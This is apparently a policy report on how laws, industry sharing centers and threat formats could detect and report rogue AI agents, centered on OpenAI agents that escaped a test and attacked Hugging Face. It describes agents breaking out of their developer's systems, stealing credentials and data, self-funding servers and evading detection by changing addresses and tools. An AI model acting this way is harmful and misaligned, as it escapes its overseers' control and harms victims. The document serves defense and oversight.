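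California's officials took the narrow view. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. OpenAI and the outside investigators had not yet published their full accounts. In November the state's Attorney General sued OpenAI, alleging that its lack of safeguards had led to the attack, CalMatters reported in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

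The next table shows how each rule would apply to the attack if Hugging Face became aware of the break-in on July 13 and OpenAI learned of its agents' role on July 20.

| Rule | Applied in July 2026? | Would it require a report? | From whom, and by when |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | No, according to the state | If it did, OpenAI by August 4 |
| RAISE Act and SB 315 | No | Probably not, because the definition is the same | If they did, OpenAI by July 23 |
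| EU code of practice | Yes, for signatories | Arguably | OpenAI by July 25 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No | No, since the test was not a high-risk system on the market | Nobody |
| NIS2 | Yes, where national law was in place | Possibly, if Hugging Face counts as a covered cloud company | Hugging Face by July 14, July 16 and August 16 |
| CIRCIA | No | Only if the final rule covers Hugging Face | Hugging Face by July 16 |
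| Cyber Resilience Act | No | Probably, for the flaws in Artifactory | Artifactory's developer, within 24 hours of learning that attackers had used them |
| US securities rule | Yes | No, since neither company was publicly traded | Nobody |

The EU code is the closest fit among the AI rules because it covers cyberattacks and OpenAI has signed it. However, most of the agents ran on an unreleased model, so the company could argue that the duty did not apply. KQED reported that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities.

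The Cyber Resilience Act has a different gap. It defines an actively exploited flaw as one that a "malicious actor" has used without the system owner's permission, and a lawyer could argue that an AI agent in its own developer's test is not a malicious actor. Regulators should settle this in guidance, because other customers need the fix no matter who found the flaw.

Data-breach laws could add a further duty, depending on what the agents copied. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company usually has 72 hours to notify the regulator if a breach exposes personal data.

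OpenAI announced its role on July 21, before any of these deadlines would have expired for it, so a stricter deadline for confirmed attacks would have changed little. An earlier trigger for the duty to report could have made a difference. If the law had covered the breakout that OpenAI's responders identified on June 27, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on June 30, eleven days before the agents first took data from Hugging Face. California's 15-day deadline would have expired on July 12, one day after they first took data.

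Lawmakers have already drafted wording closer to this. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have given developers 72 hours to report certain safety incidents. These included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested and the escape of model weights, if the incident demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, told Mission Local he believes it would have covered the July attack. This is plausible, but the critical-harm condition would have left room for the same dispute as under SB 53. OpenAI opposed SB 1047. In August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

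### Witnesses with no duty to report

The AI laws put the duty to report on developers and providers, who may be the last to learn of a self-sustaining agent. Suppose a prepaid cloud account is running a small open-weight model. The cloud company notices that the account has run around the clock for two months, that it is paid for from a cryptocurrency wallet, and that nobody answers messages sent to it.

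The model's developer probably has no duty under the state laws, because the model is too small, and the developer can't see the account. The cloud company did not train the model, so the state laws don't apply to it. NIS2 and CIRCIA are mainly about incidents that disrupt or compromise a company's own services, and a customer who pays on time causes no such incident. An inference provider that hosts other companies' open-weight models is in a similar position, as is a victim outside the listed sectors, such as the German wiki that agents used as a message board.

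A cryptocurrency exchange may be the only witness to a rogue AI's activity that is legally required to report anything. US exchanges must report suspicious transactions of $2,000 or more to the Treasury Department within 30 days of detecting them. They don't need to prove a crime, and federal law protects them from lawsuits over the report. But an AI agent that earned small sums through lawful work might never look suspicious.

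SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require a channel for voluntary reports from the public, which a cloud company could use. The state offices must review developers' reports, but they only "may" review those from the public. This priority is unhelpful for detecting rogue agents, because outsiders may be the only people who can see an agent that has no operator.

The arrangement resembles a disease law that binds vaccine makers but not doctors or laboratories. Lawmakers could extend the duty to cloud companies and inference providers without requiring them to inspect every customer. US online services, for instance, must report child sexual abuse material once they know about it but do not have to search for it. A similar rule for agents would need a written case definition so that companies knew which accounts to report. It would also give companies a reason not to check their accounts, because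 checking could create a duty to report.

### Penalties and protection

SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek. The penalty applies only to large developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a single fine is always less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers must report too, but the law sets no penalty for them. New York allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. NIS2 requires countries to set the maximum fine for the most important organizations at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

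A fine deters a company only if it expects to be caught. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, according to Mission Local. The law's first annual summary of incidents is due on January 1, 2027. If it lists none, readers will not know whether no incidents occurred, the definition excluded them, or developers did not report them. Disease agencies can estimate how many cases they miss by comparing doctors' reports with laboratory records, but California has no second source to compare with developers' reports.

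Employees can partly fill that gap. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against staff who report a serious danger or a violation to the Attorney General, but it covers only staff whose job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other staff have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 does not protect outside evaluators, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Illinois's law also protects whistleblowers, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, though New York's labor law offers some general protection.

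Companies themselves get less protection. The state laws exempt their reports from public-records requests, which protects trade secrets, but do not guarantee that a report won't lead to a lawsuit. CIRCIA goes further by barring regulators from basing an enforcement action solely on a report and barring lawsuits against a company for filing one. Under NIS2, notification alone must not increase a company's liability.

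The lawsuit against OpenAI shows why this matters. A company that discloses an incident gives prosecutors a place to start, when it might have escaped notice by saying nothing. Arnold and Llerena likewise point out that under voluntary disclosure, the most cooperative companies attract the most scrutiny. It would be more sensible to protect the report itself and leave companies liable for the underlying conduct than to grant full immunity, which would let a careless developer avoid responsibility by filing a report.

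### Short deadlines and staged reports

A short deadline gives others time to protect themselves, but early information is often wrong, as the first explanations from both Hugging Face and OpenAI were in July. Reporting quickly also takes up the time of responders who are still trying to stop the attack.

Staged reports ask only for what a company is likely to know at each point. Under NIS2, the 24-hour warning mainly must state whether the company suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected. The 72-hour notice adds a first assessment of the severity and any signs of compromise that others can search for. The final report covers the cause and the remedies. The EU code for AI models works similarly, with updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

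The state AI laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, let a developer amend its report but don't require it to, so an early mistake could stay on file. The report only has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena say a useful report would also include how the company detected the incident, how long it took to respond and whether there had been earlier warning signs. They suggest a simple notice first and a thorough report once the emergency is over.

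The stages of reporting a rogue agent could follow the tiers of a case definition. A suspected case would need a notice within about a day, giving the server addresses, account names and times involved, and whether the agent was still running. A fuller report would follow when the case became probable, with evidence about the model and who had authorized it. The final report would correct earlier mistakes and record how many agents took part. Most suspected cases would be false alarms, so the first notice should take minutes to complete and carry no presumption of fault.

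The first notices would be most useful if they all went to one office. An analyst with a June notice from OpenAI and a July notice from Hugging Face might have spotted the shared host name before the companies did. Under current rules, OpenAI's notice would go to a state emergency office or the EU's AI Office, while Hugging Face's would go to a cyber agency. The recipients would not necessarily see each other's notices.

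## Voluntary sharing through industry centers

Companies can also pool reports without being legally required to. They have done so in cyber defense since the late 1990s through information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), membership bodies that each serve one sector, such as banking, health care or water. A similar center for reports on rogue agents could include the cloud companies and other witnesses that the AI reporting laws leave out.

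### How a center works

Most ISACs are nonprofits funded largely by their members. FS-ISAC, the financial sector's center, opened in 1999 and charges large institutions more than small ones. The center for US state and local governments began charging for membership after its federal funding ended in September 2025.

Suppose a bank finds a malicious file on two office computers after employees open a fake invoice. Its report might travel through FS-ISAC like this:

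1. **Select.** The bank's analysts pick out indicators that other banks could search for, such as the sender's address and the file's fingerprint. They remove customers' names and add a label that limits who may see the report.
2. **Submit.** They upload the report to the center and can ask it to withhold the bank's name.
3. **Review.** The center's analysts check whether other members have seen the same file, and remove duplicates and harmless addresses.
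4. **Alert.** The center sends members the indicators and some advice. Members' software can search for the indicators automatically if they arrive in a common format.
5. **Follow up.** A second bank searches its records, finds that it received the file three days earlier, and tells the center. The analysts now know that the attack is older and wider than the first bank thought.

The labels come from the Traffic Light Protocol, a standard that an international association of incident-response teams maintains.

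| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the people who received it directly |
| Amber | The recipient's organization and its clients, if they need to know; a stricter version excludes clients |
| Green | The wider community of defenders, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

The labels work mainly through trust, because a member that leaks an amber report will soon find that others stop sharing with it.

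A cloud company that found a suspicious prepaid account could file a similar report, listing the server addresses and the cryptocurrency wallet that paid the bills. Other cloud companies could then search for the same wallet. An amber label would help because an agent with internet access can read public warnings, just as the laboratory worm read security advisories.

### Why companies hold back

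A company that reports an attack has already suffered it, so most of the benefit of reporting goes to others. Suppose a report costs a bank $2,000 in staff time and saves each of 50 other banks $1,000. The group makes a net gain of $48,000, but the bank that reported loses $2,000. If every bank waits for the others to report, no attacks are reported. Some groups, such as the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose members are mostly security companies, prevent this free riding by making contributions a condition of membership.

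Companies also worry that customers will sue them for passing on data, that antitrust authorities will object to competitors exchanging information, and that news of an attack will drive customers away. Experts who advised the Government Accountability Office (GAO) on *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), they also thought uncertainty about liability was a main reason companies were reluctant to share information about AI tools.

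### The 2015 information-sharing act

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share threat information under its terms, and exempts what they share from public-records requests (Congressional Research Service, *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, 2026). It also restricts how regulators may use the information, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). In return, companies must remove personal information that is not directly related to the threat. Sharing is voluntary, and the act does little to reduce reputational risks or free riding.

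Congress gave the act a ten-year life, and it expired on September 30, 2025. Since then Congress has renewed it only for short periods.

| Period | Status of the protections |
|---|---|
| October 1 to November 12, 2025 | Lapsed |
| November 12, 2025 to January 30, 2026 | In force |
| January 31 to February 3, 2026 | Lapsed |
| February 3 to September 30, 2026 | In force |
| October 1 to December 11, 2026 | In force under a stopgap funding bill |

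The February renewal was retroactive to the original expiration, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. That should protect companies that shared information during the gaps, although they could not have counted on it at the time.

As of late November, Congress had not agreed to extend the act beyond December 11. A coalition of 35 industry groups wants a ten-year renewal in the annual defense bill, and the version the House passed in July includes one. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, is blocking any long renewal. He wants it to ban federal officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Paul of confusing the act with CISA, the federal cyber defense agency,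 which has the same initials.

The lapses seem to have done less damage than some people feared. The Congressional Research Service warned that exchanges between companies "may collapse" without the act. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", although the uncertainty may have discouraged organizations from starting to share. His evidence is reassuring about established groups and short gaps that most people expected Congress to close, but a center for rogue agents would depend on organizations that are new to sharing.

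The act does not specifically mention AI, so it is also unclear how much of the evidence about rogue agents it covers. Daniel thinks its definitions could cover much of what is needed but would benefit from an update. The act is about threats to the security of computer systems, so it would easily cover the stolen credentials and server addresses from the July attack on Hugging Face. A self-sustaining agent that rents a server, pays on time and attacks nobody might not count as such a threat. The act also excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms. It might therefore not protect a cloud company that warned others about such an agent.

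### The decline of Automated Indicator Sharing

CISA has run Automated Indicator Sharing, a free government exchange, since 2016. A participant signs an agreement and connects a server, which sends and receives indicators without anyone having to read them first. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tracked the exchange's use in *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

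| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The number of indicators depended heavily on a few contributors, so it was a poor measure of changes in cyberattacks. It fell by 92% in 2022, mainly because one federal agency, which had supplied about 9 million indicators, stopped taking part. The agency had unspecified security concerns, according to The Record. The recovery in 2024 came mostly from one security company that had joined in March. It added more than 4 million entries to each of two collections, and without it the total would have been below 2.3 million.

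The fall in participants is harder to dismiss. The inspector general blamed CISA for not doing enough to recruit and keep them. Of the 135 participants the inspector general asked for feedback, only 10 gave it. They found the service useful, but satisfied users were probably more likely to reply. The service costs about $1 million a month, or roughly $114,000 a year for each of its 2024 participants. Some participants are ISACs that can pass indicators on to their own members, so the service reaches more organizations than the table counts.

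CISA told the inspector general that it had no near-term plans to close the service, even if the act expired. The service's history suggests that a center tracking rogue agents should not measure success by the volume of data shared, because ten well-documented sightings from ten cloud companies would be more useful than a million addresses from one.

### What exists for AI

The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that large AI developers fund, has the most developed arrangement. Its six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have all signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to the most advanced models. The Forum's director described the agreement to Congress in June and asked the government to clarify what antitrust and export-control law lets members share (Meserole 2026, in *The AI Security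 Landscape*). His request suggests that legal uncertainty still limits the exchange.

Three of the six members, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also run the largest Western cloud services, so the agreement could in principle connect developers with companies that rent out computers. It would still leave out smaller cloud companies, cryptocurrency exchanges and most victims. Hugging Face is not a member, and neither is Z.ai or any of the other Chinese companies behind the strongest open-weight models. The Forum has not published enough about what members exchange for outsiders to judge how well the agreement works.

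The US government proposed a separate AI-ISAC, led by DHS, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. In February 2026 a senior CISA official, Nick Andersen, said the plan was still a "pre-decisional memo" and that he knew of no timeline, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. DHS does not appear to have launched the center by early December 2026.

CISA also plans to create a broader council called ANCHOR-CI. It is meant to succeed an advisory council where companies and agencies could discuss threats to critical infrastructure in private until DHS closed it in March 2025. Such a council is suited to planning and policy, but it would not replace a center that sends out indicators within hours.

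President Trump announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", on October 4, 2026. Its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure and civil society groups, as Geller (2026) reports in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. CISA has been absent from public discussion of the task force. Experts quoted in Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) said this could hamper the task force's work with infrastructure companies, which usually deal with CISA.

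At its November 12 meeting, the task force discussed how infrastructure companies could report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). The vice chair also described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and share security information. These are the right subjects, but a task force of advisers cannot give companies legal protection, and the act that provides it was due to expire within a month.

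### A new center or the existing ones

The IT-ISAC, the center for technology companies, opposes a new center. In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, it argues that AI is one tool among many and that nobody has set up a center just for phishing. Existing centers discuss AI-related threats and exchange information through a national council. The government could already send them what it knows, and each center understands how an attack would affect its own sector. Meserole also prefers to strengthen existing channels, because building on trusted relationships is faster than creating an institution. Both speak for organizations that a new center might compete with, but the slow progress of the AI-ISAC supports their position.

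The case for a dedicated center is that it would give agencies and companies one formal channel for sharing information about AI-related vulnerabilities, threats and incidents. Andersen said officials wanted to avoid duplicating private efforts and to find the right balance between government and industry leadership. A government role could also bring in classified intelligence and companies that would not join a group run by AI developers.

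The IT-ISAC's argument is strong when applied to criminals who use AI, because a bank can block a malicious file without knowing who or what wrote it. It is weaker for rogue agents, because the evidence about one is likely to be spread across several sectors. Each piece could look unimportant to analysts at separate sector centers, and those who know little about AI might file it as ordinary crime.

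A sensible compromise would be a small team of AI specialists within an existing center, with permission to search reports from other sectors. It could start work sooner than a new institution and would not depend on one government budget. Daniel told Roll Call that CISA had been sending fewer alerts over the past year, which he attributed to cuts to staff and funding.

### When a member's own model is the source

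ISACs normally assume that the member making a report is the victim, so their usual protections can work against the people at risk when a developer reports its own rogue agent. Withholding a victim's name does little harm because other members can still block the attacker, but withholding the developer's name could leave a victim unable to contact the only people who can stop the agent. The member that submits a report also chooses its sharing label, so a developer could mark the report red and prevent the center from warning the company under attack.

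Developers have more to lose from reporting, too. The 2015 act can protect a company from a lawsuit over sharing threat information, but not from a lawsuit over an attack its agent carried out, such as California's against OpenAI. Reuters reports that OpenAI and other AI companies often disclosed further breakouts weeks or months later, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. The companies may have told one another sooner in private. In some cases, such as Anthropic's three break-ins, they had nothing to share because they had not yet noticed the incidents.

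Sharing among developers would still be useful. If OpenAI had told the Forum about the breakout it found on June 27, Anthropic might have searched its own test runs a month earlier. But the notice would not have reached Hugging Face, so OpenAI would also have needed a way to warn outsiders.

An ordinary report from the victim, Hugging Face, might have worked better, because OpenAI could have recognized its own server's name in the evidence even if it had never reported anything itself. For this to work, members have to search their own systems for signs that they are the attacker, which they have little reason to do when the threat comes from outside. They also have to admit to a match. A center could make both conditions of membership, and its rules could let staff warn a likely victim whatever the report's label.

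Aviation has a system for people to report their own mistakes. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collects reports from US pilots and removes their names. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but the waiver does not cover accidents or crimes. A similar rule for AI developers could have encouraged OpenAI to report the breakout of June 27 while leaving it fully liable for the attack two weeks later.

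## Common formats for describing threats

Members of a sharing center can search for a threat automatically only if warnings arrive in a form their software can read. Suppose one cloud company writes "odd server, 203.0.113.24, 12/03" and another writes "bot-like customer, see spreadsheet". A person might work out that both describe the same agent, but most software could not, and nobody could be sure whether the date is December 3 or March 12. Health laboratories avoid this confusion with standard codes for tests and results. Cyber defenders write warnings in a standard format and use catalogs that give each method of attack a name and a number.

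### STIX and TAXII

The usual format is STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), which the standards body OASIS maintains. A STIX record consists of objects, each with named fields. These are the most useful ones for rogue agents:

- **Indicator.** A pattern to search for, such as traffic to a certain address, with a start date and an optional expiry date.
- **Infrastructure.** The servers and services that an attacker uses.
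- **Attack pattern.** A method of attack, usually with its number in a catalog.
- **Sighting.** A statement that someone saw the thing described, with the dates and the number of times.
- **Relationship.** A link between two objects, such as "indicates" or "uses".

A sighting is recorded separately from the indicator it refers to, so fifty companies can report the same address without each writing a new warning, and analysts can see how far the threat has spread.

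TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information) is the standard way to send these records. A center runs a server that holds collections of records. A member's software connects over an encrypted link, downloads everything added since its last connection and loads the new indicators into the member's search tools. Members with permission can add records the same way. CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing uses both standards.

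### The ATT&CK and ATLAS catalogs

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, maintains ATT&CK, a catalog of methods attackers have used. A tactic is the attacker's goal, such as stealing passwords, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Version 20, released on October 13, 2026, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for attacks on organizations' computers, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Version 20 added several AI-related techniques and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

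ATT&CK's shared numbers let analysts compare incidents that different people investigated, provided everyone uses the same version. When Anthropic matched 832 banned accounts to version 18, the most common tactic was "defense evasion", which appeared in 84.4% of them (Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*). In April, version 19 split that tactic into "stealth" and "defense impairment" (MITRE (2026), in *Updates*, April). Anyone comparing Anthropic's figures with later ones will have to recode them, much as analysts had to allow for China's changing definitions of a COVID-19 case.

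ATLAS is MITRE's counterpart to ATT&CK for AI systems. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in ATLAS as of September 2025. That release included the first 14 entries aimed at agents, which MITRE developed with the security company Zenity. By May 2026, MITRE (2026) listed 16 tactics and 101 techniques. The increase is a poor measure of new threats from agents, because some of the additions are ordinary hacking methods carried over from ATT&CK.

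Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that ATLAS now has monthly releases. A project with 16 companies, which finished its latest phase in April, contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. The July release of the ATLAS data file (MITRE, 2026) gives a date and an evidence grade for each entry. "Demonstrated" means that someone has shown the technique working in a realistic test, and "realized" means that attackers have used it.

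| Added | Technique | What happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | An attacker gets a victim's agent to send data out | Realized |
| November 25, 2025 | Generate Malicious Commands | An attacker has a model write commands during the attack | Realized |
| January 28, 2026 | Deploy AI Agent | An attacker starts an agent inside the victim's systems | Realized |
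| January 30, 2026 | Escape to Host | An attacker breaks out of an isolated environment | Demonstrated |
| March 30, 2026 | AI Agent Tool Poisoning | An attacker tampers with a tool that agents use | Realized |
| July 31, 2026 | Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts | An attacker publishes harmful models, data or tools | Realized |

These entries all assume an attacker who uses an agent or attacks someone else's. "Deploy AI Agent" comes closest to covering a rogue agent. According to its description, an agent making its own decisions "represents a loss of control for the adversary". An analyst can still use the catalogs to record a rogue agent's individual steps. Elastic did this for the July attack on Hugging Face and listed 11 techniques and sub-techniques (eight from ATT&CK and three from ATLAS), all of which would fit a human intruder equally well.

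Anthropic had the same difficulty with its banned accounts. All 13,873 actions it recorded fit existing ATT&CK categories, but no category covered an AI system choosing its own next step or running a whole attack. The Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 received the maximum score of 100 on Anthropic's risk scale, yet it used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. The score is weak evidence that autonomy makes attacks more dangerous, because Anthropic based it partly on how much the model contributed. But the comparison does show that an investigator cannot tell from a list of techniques whether a person or an AI system was making the decisions.

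### A worked record

Suppose a cloud company finds that a server on a prepaid account has been running an agent since October 3. Nobody answers the company's messages, and a cryptocurrency wallet pays the bills. On November 28 the agent's files appeared on a second server. The company's STIX record might contain the following:

| Object | Content |
|---|---|
| Identity | The cloud company, as the author |
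| Infrastructure | Two rented servers, first seen on October 3 and November 28 |
| Network addresses | 203.0.113.24 and 203.0.113.57 |
| File | The fingerprint of the program that starts the agent |
| Indicator | Traffic to either address, valid from December 1 to December 15 |
| Attack pattern | Acquire Infrastructure (ATT&CK T1583) |
| Sighting | The company saw the indicator 14 times between November 28 and December 1 |
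| Relationships | The indicator *indicates* the infrastructure, which *consists of* the two addresses |

Another company's software could start searching for the addresses and the file immediately. The agent itself is harder to classify. STIX defines a threat actor as a person, group or organization believed to have malicious intent, malware as malicious code, and a tool as legitimate software that attackers can misuse. An agent that supports itself through honest work fits none of these well. If one company files it as malware and another as a threat actor, a search of either category will miss the other company's reports.

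The record also leaves out most of what an investigator needs to apply a case definition.

| Fact | Closest standard option | What is missing | Possible values for a new field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model family | A software object with a name and version | Whether the model was making the decisions | Model name, how identified, unknown |
| Human direction | None | Whether a person chose targets or approved steps | Directed, approved at some steps, none found, unknown |
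| Operator status | An identity object for the operator | Whether the operator authorized the activity and can stop it | In control, lost control, unreachable, unknown |
| Copying | The label "worm", if filed as malware | Which copy came from which | Original, copy of another case, unknown |
| Source of funds | None | Who pays for the computing | Operator, theft, agent's own earnings, unknown |

Each field needs "unknown" as a separate value. Otherwise, a company that never looked for a human operator would file the same record as one that searched for weeks and found nobody. STIX has a confidence score from 0 to 100, but it is as subjective as the confidence levels in cyber attribution. A record should therefore also give the case's tier and the version of the case definition used to assign it.

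### Adding the missing fields

STIX allows anyone to add fields through an extension, which works like this:

1. An organization publishes a definition that names the new fields and lists the permitted values.
2. A company adds the fields to its records, along with the definition's identification number.
3. Software that has the definition reads the new fields. Other software can ignore them and still use the addresses and fingerprints.

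Some platforms already use custom objects for cryptocurrency wallets, which the standard also lacks. MITRE publishes ATT&CK as STIX data, with custom object types for things such as tactics, and also offers ATLAS in STIX form. Custom types can therefore spread widely if a trusted organization maintains them. But if every sharing center wrote its own extension, one would record "operator unreachable" where another recorded "owner unknown", and software would again fail to match them.

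No STIX extension for rogue agents appeared to be in common use by early December 2026. The nearest proposal, from Guru and colleagues, is for ATT&CK to add categories for autonomous behavior that cut across existing techniques. Anthropic was discussing changes with MITRE in June, but MITRE's summary of version 20 does not mention such categories. These categories would help describe how an agent links its steps together. Operator status and source of funds are facts about a case, not methods of attack, so they belong in the STIX record.

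CISA would be a natural sponsor for an extension, since it attaches STIX files to many of its warnings about particular attackers. In May, CISA (2026) and five partner agencies issued guidance on agents, but it was meant to help organizations adopt them carefully.

### Why addresses and fingerprints expire

A file fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file's contents. It almost never matches the wrong file, but changing a single character in the file produces a different code. Verizon reported in 2016 that 99% of the malware fingerprints in one of its large data sets appeared for 58 seconds or less, and that most appeared only once. Addresses usually last longer, but an attacker can rent a new server in minutes, and the old address may pass to an innocent customer. This is why the indicator in the worked record expires after two weeks.

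Even current indicators cover only a small part of what attackers use. In 2020, Bouwman and colleagues compared the feeds of two leading commercial vendors. For 22 attack groups that both vendors tracked, only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators overlapped on average. The shared indicators reached one vendor's customers about a month later than the other's. Early reports about rogue agents could overlap just as little, so failing to match two reports would be weak evidence that they describe different agents.

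Agents make the problem worse because they can write new tools for each machine. MITRE warns that model-generated commands are harder to detect because their signature keeps changing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also kept moving their communications between ordinary public services. Elastic says this rarely leaves a lasting address to block.

The file containing the model's weights might stay the same for months. But if the agent runs an unmodified open-weight model, that file has the same fingerprint as every legitimate copy, so a search would mostly find innocent users. Further tuning would make the fingerprint distinctive, but changing the weights again would produce a new one. The files that hold the agent's instructions and memories are more distinctive from the start, but the agent may rewrite them every day.

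Behavior usually lasts longer because an attacker still has to accomplish certain things, whatever tools it uses. For attacks like the one on Hugging Face, Elastic recommends watching for four outcomes:

- A data-processing program unexpectedly starts a command line or a downloader.
- A program collects passwords or keys.
- Someone uses those credentials in an unusual way.
- A newly installed program, or one connected with an AI tool, contacts an unfamiliar destination.

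These rules would still work if the attacker changed its address or rewrote its script, but they would also flag some legitimate administrators. Elastic, which sells the rules, matched them to the attack afterwards using public accounts and simulated data, so it is still uncertain how well they would detect a new agent. They would also miss an agent that rents a server and attacks nobody. A useful behavioral rule for that agent might combine months of continuous activity with payments from a wallet that has no known owner.

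Expired indicators are worth keeping because they can connect two investigations long after blocking them has become pointless. The host name and storage account did this in the Hugging Face incident. A center should stop members' software from blocking an expired address, but let analysts search for it in old records.

### The Diamond Model

Analysts also need to organize the traces they have matched, and one way is the Diamond Model, which Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz published in 2013. It describes an attack by four linked features: the adversary, its capability, the infrastructure it uses and the victim. An analyst who knows one feature uses it to look for the others. In the worked example, the server address is infrastructure, and records of what the server contacted could reveal victims.

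Bollinger and colleagues applied the model to a rogue AI agent in their Arcadia paper and believe they were the first to do so. They chose it because it concentrates on what analysts can observe, tolerates empty corners and is already familiar to investigators. For their power-seeking agent, the corners look like this:

| Corner | Content |
|---|---|
| Adversary | A capable agent, possibly including copies with the same weights and goals |
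| Capability | Programming, persuasive writing and planning, all of which may improve with more computing power |
| Infrastructure | Rented or stolen computing, access to models, payment accounts and stored copies |
| Victim | The developer first, then cloud companies and the public, mostly because they have resources the agent can use |

They also found that the comparison with human attackers fails in places. An agent has no associates to trace, its goals may be impossible to infer, and it could gather resources in hours when a human campaign would take weeks. Investigators can partly make up for the lack of associates by asking which company built the AI model and who deployed it, but these origins become harder to trace as the agent moves to its own servers. The format is even less informative about an agent that misuses access its institution gave it, because all the infrastructure is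 authorized.

Another problem is that the corners overlap for an AI agent. A human attacker who loses a server can rent another, but a self-sustaining agent may itself run on the server, so seizing every copy's server would stop the attack. The same model weights would also appear under both adversary and capability, so analysts who treat the corners as independent evidence could count one discovery twice.

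Elastic applied the model to the July attack soon after it happened. It listed OpenAI's models as the adversary and Hugging Face as the victim, and added OpenAI as a second victim because the agents had broken out of its systems. These labels are accurate, but they omit that OpenAI was also the operator. The model has no feature for an organization that is responsible for an attack it did not want. The 2013 version allows for a "customer" who benefits from the adversary's work, but that label would be misleading for OpenAI. If the operator were added as a fifth feature, other companies could see whom to contact, or that there is no one to contact.

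## Shared collections of specimens and samples

Addresses and fingerprints let other companies search for a known agent, but investigators need the material itself to learn how the agent works. Virologists and antivirus companies have pooled comparable material for years. GISAID, a nonprofit database, holds genetic sequences of viruses, and VirusTotal, a service owned by Google, holds suspicious computer files. Both rely on voluntary contributions, but they offer contributors very different terms.

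### GISAID and its access agreement

In the mid-2000s, several governments withheld data on H5N1 bird flu. They feared that foreign scientists would publish the findings first, or that foreign companies would use the viruses to make vaccines their countries could not afford. GISAID opened in 2008 with a compromise. Under the access agreement for its flu database (GISAID, 2011), depositors keep their rights in the data, and anyone who accepts the terms can use it free of charge. Users must credit the laboratories that took and sequenced each sample and make "best efforts" to collaborate with the laboratory that took the sample. They may not share the data with anyone who hasn't accepted the terms. GISAID also checks users' identities.

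GISAID's terms attracted depositors. Science's *Coronavirus sequence trove sparks frustration* reported that the collection held more than 700,000 coronavirus genomes from over 160 countries in early 2021, and it has since passed 17 million. GISAID says the average country shares about 90% of its COVID-19 sequences nowhere else.

Laboratories often upload sequences of a new virus within 24 to 48 hours, according to Think Global Health's *To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database*. In November 2021, laboratories in southern Africa uploaded the first Omicron genomes, and WHO named the variant within days. Routine samples took much longer. Kalia and colleagues found in 2021 that the median delay from taking a sample to submitting its sequence was about two weeks in the UK and almost three months in Canada.

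### Complaints about GISAID

In 2021, a dozen scientists told Science that GISAID had an opaque application process, interrupted access without explanation and sent threatening legal letters. In March 2023, GISAID suspended the scientists who had analyzed Chinese data from the Wuhan market linked to the first COVID-19 cases. In its email, GISAID (2023) cited a complaint by the Chinese data generators and said the scientists had not answered a request for comment. According to The Hindu, one of the scientists said they had sent proof of their attempts to collaborate and that GISAID had restored their access.

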